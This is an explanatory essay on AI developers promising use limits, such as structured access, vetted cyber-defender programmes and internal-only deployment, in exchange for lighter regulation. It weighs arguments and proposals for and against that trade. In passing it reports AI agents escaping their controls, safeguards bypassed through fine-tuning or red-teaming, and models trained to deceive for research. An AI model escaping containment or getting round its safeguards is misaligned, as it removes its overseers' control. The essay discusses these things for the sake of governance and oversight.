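# Promised Limits on Use in Exchange for Lighter Regulation of Risky AI Work

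## What is offered and what is asked in return

Companies that develop artificial intelligence sometimes promise to restrict how people use a dangerous model, and expect lighter regulation in return. The promise, a *use limit*, may cover where the model runs, who may use it, for what purpose, or what may leave the controlled setting. The lighter regulation, or *leniency*, can range from an exemption in a statute to a parliament's decision that it need not legislate. People who work on AI regulation disagree about whether this trade, *the exchange*, is a good one.

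A promised limit on use matters most for hazardous models, meaning AI models that could do serious harm if they were misused, were stolen, or acted outside their controlled setting. Software security is the clearest example, because a model that is good at finding flaws in programs helps both the people who repair them and the people who break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, gave such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 organisations instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that about 150 further organisations would get access once they met the company's security requirements. The announcement contains no request to regulators, so it is an example of a use limit on its own. The restriction would become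 half of an exchange if someone cited it as a reason to regulate less.

### Weights, structured access and internal use

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model or change it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can bypass the developer's built-in safeguards, and nobody can recall weights once the developer has released them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

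A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights, an arrangement called structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. The developer keeps the file and runs the model on its own computers, while users send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore choose who gets an account, refuse some kinds of request, monitor users and cut them off. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* recounts that OpenAI offered GPT-3, an early language model, this way and forbade uses such as targeted political advertising.

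Publishing most of a model and holding back a piece works much less well than structured access. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive outputs and so released it without the last bit of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and could use the full model. With structured access, a developer can also release one model under two sets of rules. According to Lawfare, Anthropic gave selected cyber defenders a model with few safeguards, called Mythos 5, and gave the public the same underlying model as Fable 5, which passed questions about cybersecurity, chemistry or biology to a weaker model.

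Internal use goes a step further. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system still does work, such as writing code or running experiments, and may be less restrained than anything on sale. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch new training runs. Outsiders see none of this, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers testing the product.

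### The four parts

The exchange breaks down into four parts:

1. The hazard: what could go wrong, and by what route. A customer may misuse the model, a thief may take the weights, or the model itself may do something nobody wanted.
2. The use limit: what the developer undertakes to do or not to do.
3. The check: how anyone other than the developer would find out that the limit had failed.
4. The leniency: what the regulator gives up, for how long, and on what conditions.

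The parts of the exchange have to fit one another. A list of approved customers does not prevent theft. A limit without a check is only a statement of intent, however sincere. If leniency continues after a breach, the developer has little reason to avoid one. Much of the disagreement about the exchange arises because developers describe the limit while critics ask about the check.

### What a limit restricts, and who can enforce it

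Some limits restrict where the work is done. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that scientists who train AI on sensitive data about dangerous microbes do so inside "trusted research environments", which are isolated computers with no inbound internet and tight controls on installing software. The proposal would also restrict outputs by barring researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Restricting where a model is trained would achieve little if the finished model could be taken elsewhere.

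Other limits restrict who may use a model and for what purpose, usually both together. OpenAI's programme for security professionals admits people and organisations approved in advance. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, customers may use the models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" and only through approved credentials, which they may not share with third parties. According to OpenAI's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, they may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would turn this into a general scheme. Anyone could use low-risk educational models anonymously, users of research models would have to identify themselves, and the most capable models would go only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with full logging.

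Of these, purpose is the hardest to police. A defender and an attacker can type the same request, word for word.

Limits also differ in who can enforce them. A developer's own policy binds it least. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that leading AI laboratories report on themselves and revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. Industry bodies do somewhat better because they can bind their members. But they cannot reach a company that does not join, or a person running openly published weights at home, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes.

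OpenAI's contract terms mostly bind the customer. Customers must report suspected misuse immediately, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. Nothing in the terms obliges OpenAI to keep the programme narrow, and a member of the public who would suffer from a looser one is not a party to the agreement. A contract restrains the developer only if the other party wants the limit kept and can sue over it, as a government buyer might.

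A licence is permission that a public authority grants on stated conditions and can withdraw. A statute binds every company it covers, including those that promised nothing. Only licences and statutes let the state punish a developer for breaking the limit itself. Both also take away the developer's freedom to change its mind, and that freedom is a large part of why companies find voluntary promises attractive.

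### Forms of leniency

The most definite form of lighter regulation is a written exemption, such as the one for research in the European Union's AI Act. Article 2(6), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Recital 25, an explanatory passage available on the AI Act Explorer, also exempts product testing before the products reach the market or enter service, but the Act's duties apply once they do. The Act still covers a general-purpose system that someone happens to use for research.

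A legislature can reach a similar result by leaving a gap in enforcement. Kwon and Casper describe the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US federal bill whose enforcement would apply only to systems released outside the company. A developer that used its model only internally would face no penalties, whatever the model could do.

Leniency can also include protection from lawsuits or fines. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give certified developers immunity from tort claims (civil suits for damages) when other people misuse their models. Developers would lose this immunity if they acted recklessly or deceitfully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses reduced penalties for companies that discover violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Neither proposal requires a limit on use in return,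 but a regulator could easily add one. A government can also offer permission by dropping a licence requirement for named recipients, as the US Commerce Department did for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

The vaguest form of leniency is a decision not to legislate. When firms adopt restraint to make a stricter public rule less likely, they practise *pre-emption by self-restraint*, and biologists have faced suspicion of something similar since the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. This kind of leniency may be worth more to a developer than any exemption, and it is the hardest to take back. A regulator can attach conditions to a written exemption, and a court can rule that a company has fallen outside it. But if no law was passed, a developer that drops its promise has breached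 no legal conditions, and the legislature has to start from nothing.

### Why a model is not a microbe or a drug

Confinement, the practice of keeping a hazard inside a controlled setting, is much older than AI. Laboratories confine microbes, and regulators confine some drugs to research. Shevlane compares structured access to how DNA-printing laboratories screen their orders. The comparison is useful, but two properties of AI models limit it.

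A copy of a model costs almost nothing. A second batch of a drug takes ingredients, equipment and people who know the process. A microbe multiplies by itself, but somebody still has to carry it out, keep it alive and grow it. Weights are a file: the thief's copy works exactly as well as the original, and the original is still there the next morning, so nobody notices a gap on the shelf. (Running a large model does take expensive hardware. That narrows the set of people who can use a stolen copy, though not the set who can pass it on.)

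A query to an AI model leaves no physical trace, whereas vials or tablets can be counted against a ledger. When an employee asks a model for a way into a water company's network, the main record is whatever log the developer's own computers keep. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use, since the monitor must first know everywhere it runs. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely.

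Before any leak, these same properties make a model easier to control than a microbe. The developer can record every request and cut off every outside user at once, which no drug manufacturer can do with tablets people already have at home. After a leak, the developer has very little control. Even if the weights never leak, other people may learn to build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can gather weights on secured servers, but the know-how behind them is in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation.

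### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The law requires outside testers to examine any hazardous model for 90 days before customers may use it. The company offers to give only fifty approved defenders access to the model, including banks, hospital networks and makers of operating systems, and asks the regulator to waive the 90-day examination.

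Harm could occur by all three routes. A customer could use the model to attack someone else's network, a thief could steal the weights, and the model, which runs programs as part of its work, could access systems it shouldn't.

The use limit restricts people and purpose. It gives access to only the fifty organisations, and each may examine only software that it owns or has permission to test. The company also restricts place by keeping the weights on its own servers. The offer does not restrict outputs, which is a serious gap. A bank that discovers a flaw in widely used software also learns how to attack everyone else who uses it, and could easily pass that knowledge on. Fifty organisations can also mean many more users. If each gives logins to twenty employees, a thousand people can use the model, in addition to the company's own staff.

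Every request passes through the company's servers, so a log can be kept to check whether the limits are followed. The log would show that an engineer at a bank asked for flaws in some router software, but not whether the router's manufacturer had agreed. Somebody would have to ask the manufacturer. If only the company reads the log, the regulator has to take the company's word for what it contains. An outside auditor who samples the log would be a better check, as would an *embedded assessor*, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The assessor might also notice what the company's own engineers are doing with the model.

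Ninety days of testing would have covered misuse, theft and the model's own behaviour, while the limit mainly addresses misuse by customers. A regulator who waives the whole period therefore gives up checks on all three risks in return for some protection against one. A narrower waiver seems easier to defend. The regulator could drop the tests of how the general public might misuse the model, since they will not have access to it, and keep the tests of security and behaviour. The waiver should also end if more than 50 organisations get access. Project Glasswing, the nearest real counterpart, set out to grow from about 50 organisations to about 200 within two months of its start. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so a limit at one company may do little more than delay wider access to such models.

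There are four competing views of such offers. Some people argue that confined work exposes fewer people to harm and should therefore carry fewer legal duties. Others would give credit only for limits that the state sets and inspects, because a company can rewrite its own. A third group rejects the exchange because the danger remains inside the company. Toh (2026), for example, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. A fourth group objects to the limit itself because it lets a few companies or officials decide who may use a powerful tool, a criticism that Shevlane answers by proposing public rules for access. These groups disagree partly about facts, namely whether confinement holds in practice, whether research-only work stays research-only, how much an outsider can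 verify, and whether developers and governments keep their sides of a bargain once doing so becomes burdensome. They also disagree about whether promised restraint leads to leniency and, where it does, whether the public ends up better off than under the stricter rule.

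## The view that confined work should be regulated more lightly

The case for regulating confined work more lightly draws on people with different aims. Shevlane, who set out structured access in 2022, did not ask for lighter regulation, and neither did Anthropic when it restricted Mythos Preview. The people who want legal relief are mostly safety testers, along with some politicians. Their reasons are still compatible. Confinement exposes fewer people to harm, some dangerous work protects the public, regulators learn more from developers who cooperate, and lighter regulation gives developers a reason to keep their models confined.

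### Fewer people exposed

The expected harm from a model is the chance of each thing that could go wrong multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all of them. For misuse, the chance grows with the number of users. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. A product with ten million users would then have about 100 such people. A programme with 1,000 randomly chosen users would most likely have none, since the expected number is 0.01, and competent vetting should reduce that further. Requiring months of testing for everything an anonymous stranger might try is therefore a heavy burden on a developer whose model no stranger can reach.

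OpenAI made much the same point when it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets access.

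OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this approach with three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write working attack code for a published software flaw, while the version for verified defenders writes it. The defenders' version declines to run the attack on a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to a smaller group, carries it out. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so the hazard is roughly constant across the levels while the safeguards vary with the user.

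Shevlane adds that a developer that has kept the weights can still withdraw or narrow access once a model's effects on society become clear. This eases the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology's effects become visible only when it is too late to undo them. A supporter of leniency could add that a regulator may demand less proof in advance when it can reverse a mistake. But Shevlane also insists on controls that stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the limits on its use. Without those controls, an access list would not justify much leniency.

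This argument assumes that the limit holds and that most of the harm would come from outside users, since limiting who the customers are does not reduce the risk of theft or of the model itself misbehaving. If outside users would cause 30 per cent of the expected harm from a public release, shutting them out removes at most 30 per cent of it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say what that share is when they announce these programmes. The argument is weakest for internal use, though it looks strongest there at first, because a limit on customers cannot reduce any of the risks that remain when there are no customers.

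The customer list may not stay short, either. By April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced security tools.

### Dangerous work that protects people

To learn whether a model can help with an attack, a tester has to try to get that help from it. Researchers who want to know whether they could catch a deceptive model sometimes train one to deceive, then check whether their methods find the deception. A law that banned every model with known dangerous tendencies would also ban models like this, which are useful for research even though they would make terrible products.

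The best-funded version of this argument is that defenders should get a head start. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that defenders had to start work before models like Mythos Preview spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It pledged up to $100 million in usage credits. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have repaired both. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) treats the same idea as a general policy of "differential access", with options that range from promoting access, through managing it, to denying it by default.

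On this view, a long compulsory examination before release delays defenders along with everyone else. OpenAI complained of a similar delay in June 2026, when the US government asked it to release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners first. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put the number of approved customers at roughly 20. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from those who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. OpenAI supports this view only in part, because it was objecting to the restriction on who could use the model. It vets users for its most permissive models but wants its general ones widely available.

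A head start helps only if defenders use it and attackers lack equivalent tools. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, rather than finding them. A list of unrepaired flaws does little for defenders, and it would be very useful to anyone who stole it. Attackers may also already have equivalent tools. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Anthropic's Fable 5, the more restricted sibling of Mythos 5. According to ABC News, he concluded that the research revealed no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. Where that is true, confining a model protects nobody, and a regulator gains nothing by loosening its rules in exchange.

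The United Kingdom has applied the argument about protective testing in its law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People trying to prevent such images could commit a crime by checking whether a model would produce them. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law either blocked companies from doing this testing or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the Act makes it a crime to possess an AI model optimised to create such images, with up to five years in prison. It also lets the minister permit relevant organisations to possess one for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what it can do.

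This is close to a complete exchange of a use limit for relief from criminal law. But the organisation does not write its own limit. The minister decides who may test, and the full prohibition still applies to everyone else. The US has no equivalent federal protection, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

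Independent researchers who test AI models for other dangers face a related threat, largely from the developers. Most companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which safety testers need to attempt. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, an artist repeatedly lost accounts without warning after showing that Midjourney's image generator had what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Testers also risk lawsuits under US laws against unauthorised computer access and against breaking copyright locks. Lawfare describes these laws, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act, as broad enough as written to cover much good-faith research.

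A safe harbour is a promise not to punish conduct that keeps to stated rules. Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two such promises. The legal promise would be not to sue a good-faith tester who reported flaws promptly, respected other people's data and kept dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The technical promise would be not to suspend that tester's account. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. Both promises depend on how the tester behaved, so a criminal who claimed to be a researcher would gain nothing. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

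A company that waives its own right to sue still cannot exempt researchers from criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues think that governments may need to put some protections into statute. A prosecutor's policy is a weaker alternative. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding software flaws, says that the policy's wording does not necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne (2026) has since offered companies a standard promise they can adopt.

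Developers have made modest progress. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some safety research after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, but that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

The case for these protections seems strong, but it supports leniency for developers less than one might expect. Longpre and colleagues write about models already released to the public, so their argument does not involve confinement. They want to protect outsiders because outsiders check the companies' claims. A developer that cited this reasoning to avoid outside checks on its own confined work would contradict it.

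### What regulators learn from willing developers

Much of what a regulator needs to know about a model, such as which tests it failed and what it did during training, is held by the developer. A small agency cannot compel developers to hand it all over. Supporters of leniency expect developers to volunteer more when disclosure does not immediately bring new duties. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly argues that cutting off foreign access to AI security tools, including for other countries' AI safety institutes, weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis.

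The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let developers apply to have regulations modified or waived. A White House office would coordinate the agencies' answers (Mitchell, 2025, *Senate Commerce Chair Cruz releases AI ‘sandbox’ bill creating safe harbor*). From an application, the regulator would at least learn what the developer planned to do.

This view depends on leniency making developers candid, and there is little evidence that it does. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which published Shevlane's summary of structured access, has since worked on outside checking, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists frameworks for third-party compliance reviews. A GovAI researcher also co-wrote *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies treat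 the outside evaluators they already admit. It found that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, so developers can be willing to cooperate and still not share very much.

One of the more specific promises to share information followed a penalty. In June 2026 Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. After the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls this strong-arming. A regulator might get similar terms more gently by making each piece of leniency conditional on a named piece of information. This looks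 much more promising than being lenient and hoping for candour in return.

### A reason to choose confinement

If the law imposes the same duties on developers whether or not they publish their model weights, it gives them no reason to keep their models confined. Lighter duties for confined models would give them a reason, but would change a developer's decision only if the savings exceeded what it expected to gain from publishing.

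Many developers would confine their best models even without lighter regulation. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason not to give the weights away, so leniency would reward it for what it already does. Leniency might persuade a company to confine its models if it publishes weights to attract users but could also earn money from structured access. It would do less for a university laboratory because, as Shevlane points out, structured access requires computing infrastructure that many academic developers cannot afford. Shevlane suggests a shared hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide on access, which might achieve more for those laboratories than an exemption would.

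In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol because it considered this the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This shows that a developer will accept a limit to obtain something from a government, but OpenAI wanted an early end to the limit in return. A regulator that hopes to encourage lasting confinement would have to offer a reward that continues only while the model stays confined.

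### The charge of self-interest

One objection to all four arguments is that they suit the companies. A restricted release can look responsible, keep rivals from studying the product and still earn money. Anthropic, for example, set the price of Mythos Preview after the free credits at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Shevlane concedes that OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 had partly commercial motives, and that developers with something to sell may make poor or unaccountable decisions about access.

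One reply is that a limit can work even if a company adopts it for selfish reasons. A bank has selfish reasons to lock its vault, and the lock still protects depositors. That seems right, but a company's interests also affect how long it keeps a limit that starts to cost it money.

A better reply for holders of this view is to take some of the decisions away from the company. Shevlane suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses to permit. He also compares government rules on access to the ban on selling alcohol to minors, which shopkeepers must enforce whatever their own views. OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria such as identity checks. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing.

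Shevlane also disputes the idea that publishing a model would spread power more fairly, using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to do something and a power over what others do. Publishing the weights gives everyone the freedom to use the model, but no power over how a neighbour or a government uses it. Similarly, selling handcuffs in every shop would not give buyers the police's power to arrest people. Shevlane argues that society can share out the power that structured access gives developers only by placing it under wider public rules. A developer that accepts this argument can no longer ask a regulator to rely on the developer's promise alone.

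## The view that only limits set and inspected by the state should count

People who hold this view would count a use limit only once a public authority has approved the wording and can send inspectors to check compliance. They object that the company that benefits from the limit also writes it and judges its own compliance. They concede much of the case for lighter treatment, accepting that fifty vetted banks and hospitals are safer customers than the whole internet and that a sensible regulator can take this into account.

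### Why a developer's word is not enough

The developer holds most of the evidence about its model, so a regulator who hears that only vetted defenders have access cannot know whether the vetting took a week of checks or just a web form and a credit card. A careless developer can therefore make the same promise as a careful one. If the regulator rewards the promise, both get the same leniency, even though the careless developer spent less on vetting.

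Promises also need interpreting. Does a contractor working for an approved bank count as part of the bank? Does internal use include use by a subsidiary, or by a partner's engineers working in the developer's office? A company that answers such questions for itself will tend to choose the answer that lets it sell more or build faster, even if its staff are honest.

The developer also pays only part of the cost of a failure. Suppose the theft of a model would do $10 billion of damage, and the company would bear $1 billion of that through lawsuits and lost business. Better security would cost $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. Expected damage would fall by $100 million a year, so society should want the security. But the company's own expected loss would fall by only $10 million a year, so paying for the security would leave it $20 million a year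 worse off. Larger court awards would narrow the gap, but a court can't collect more than the company owns.

### Enforced self-regulation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described a middle way between trusting firms and writing every rule for them. They called it *enforced self-regulation*, and in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) it works roughly as follows:

1. The state requires each firm to write rules for its own operations.
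2. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after hearing from outside groups.
3. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and must tell the regulator if managers overrule them.
4. State inspectors check the compliance staff's work. Breaking an approved rule is breaking the law.

The invented company offers its flaw-finding model to only fifty defenders. If that limit is just a promise, admitting a fifty-first would at worst embarrass the company. Under enforced self-regulation, the company would propose the limit and defend it to the regulator, which might agree only if it could see the logs every week. Admitting a fifty-first organisation would then be an offence, even though no legislature had voted on the number. To expand, the company would first have to apply for a change to its rule.

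A uniform statute would bind every company to the same text, which seems fairer, but the text would suit companies poorly and soon be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of California's SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with too little computation to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as organisations, including how they guard secrets and watch for sabotage by insiders. A use limit suits that approach because it applies to what a company does with a model rather than how the model was built.

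Ayres and Braithwaite expected tailored rules to change faster than statutes and to win more commitment from the people who wrote them. But they also recognized that the regulator would have many more rules to read, that firms might draft theirs to evade the spirit of the law, and that compliance staff are never fully independent of the employer who pays them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so the extra reading matters less in AI. Evasive drafting is probably a bigger problem there, because few people outside those companies could spot a clever omission.

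### The August 2026 framework

Among current proposals, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes closest to this design. Under its framework, each large developer would publish safety rules for five areas of risk: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The rules would have to state how the developer tests for each risk, which results require it to act, and when it will notify the government.

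ARI is stricter than Ayres and Braithwaite about who writes the rules. The regulator would write binding minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on the companies' expertise, but "input is different from authorship". Examiners would check whether the developer follows its own rules and, separately, whether those rules are good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually help with compliance checks, but the government would always judge for itself whether the rules were adequate.

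ARI does not relax its requirements in return for confinement. Its duties apply whoever uses the model and wherever they use it, including inside the company, and passing an examination brings no immunity from lawsuits. The framework therefore provides for an approved and inspected limit, but no lighter regulation in return. A regulator could add that, for example by accepting fewer misuse tests for a model that outsiders cannot reach. But ARI also proposes a rule that no revision may reduce the public's margin of safety, so the confinement would have to protect the public at least as well as the tests it replaced.

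### Amodei's outline and the draft before it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded assessors would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Under self-regulation, one company that defects can endanger everyone,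 even if the others behave well.

The outline also includes a limit on use. A developer would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models. Anthropic has said it will voluntarily observe a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the voluntary one would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. These are medians from an uncertain model, but it is plausible that the legal version would cause the longer delay, because a company in a race can wait only briefly without falling behind unless its rivals must wait too. Amodei calls even a one-off six-week delay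 to training "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Anthropic's earlier attempt at legal drafting was poorly received. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The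 draft would also have overridden several state AI safety laws. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and on models that escape their controls.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In his November outline, Amodei calls for licensed testers and would leave states free to go further in most areas. The two documents are not quite comparable, because it is easier to be strict in an essay than in a bill. Still, the terms Anthropic circulated privately were weaker than those it defended in public six weeks later, which is a good argument for having someone outside the company write the final text.

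### Mandatory incident reports

An approved limit is of little use if the regulator doesn't learn when it fails. In August 2026, after several developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a joint event on how the government should respond. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious cases, and more government visibility into internal use (LawAI, 2026).

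The panel in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* also discussed how to make companies comply and how to prevent abuse of a reporting scheme. If every report leads to a fine, companies have a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. ARI proposes never penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but punishing knowingly false statements. This is also a form of leniency, but the developer receives it for informing the regulator rather than for making a promise.

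### Whether a regulator could keep up

Ball and Ramakrishnan write of the US government's "dearth of technical expertise", and an inspector who cannot follow a company's explanation is likely to accept it. A proposal from OpenAI illustrates the danger. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the proposal would require the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

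Part of the reply is that the state would have few developers to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and thinks that government-run assessment could be faster at that scale than building a market of private assessors. ARI proposes that the government hire examiners under special pay rules and assign a standing team to each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. It accepts that the government probably could not examine every developer continuously if their number grew.

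The exchange also allows a safer default than OpenAI's. If the ordinary rules apply until the regulator approves a limit, a slow regulator delays the developer but reduces public safety very little. This works only where strict ordinary rules already exist, and current statutes have large gaps. This default would also put officials under pressure to approve limits they had barely read.

### The charge of regulatory capture

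*Regulatory capture* means that an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe Amodei's plan. Sacks prefers to leave safety to the developers, and said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

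The economic version of the charge is that rules cost large firms proportionally less. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 10 per cent of a $100 million budget but 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion one. Current proposals address this by exempting small firms. ARI's framework covers only developers that train with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's own framework of June 2026 starts at 10²⁵ operations but also requires at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These exemptions weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a start-up would still face the cost once it reached about the size where it began to threaten the leaders.

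Company influence seems the more serious worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed rules for the race. Enforced self-regulation is especially vulnerable to such influence, because the regulator bargains with a few companies that know more than it does and may later offer its staff jobs. Private evaluators also have reasons to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expected self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". ARI proposes sending evaluators' fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of income an evaluator may earn from one developer, rotating examiners and restricting job moves between examiners and developers.

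Sacks's remedy does not follow from the charge, though. If large developers have too much influence over a regulator, leaving safety to them gives them more control. Competition rewards developers for what customers notice, and customers do not see most of what can go wrong inside a laboratory. This weakens any reply from Sacks that competition will keep developers in check.

### Officials with too much discretion

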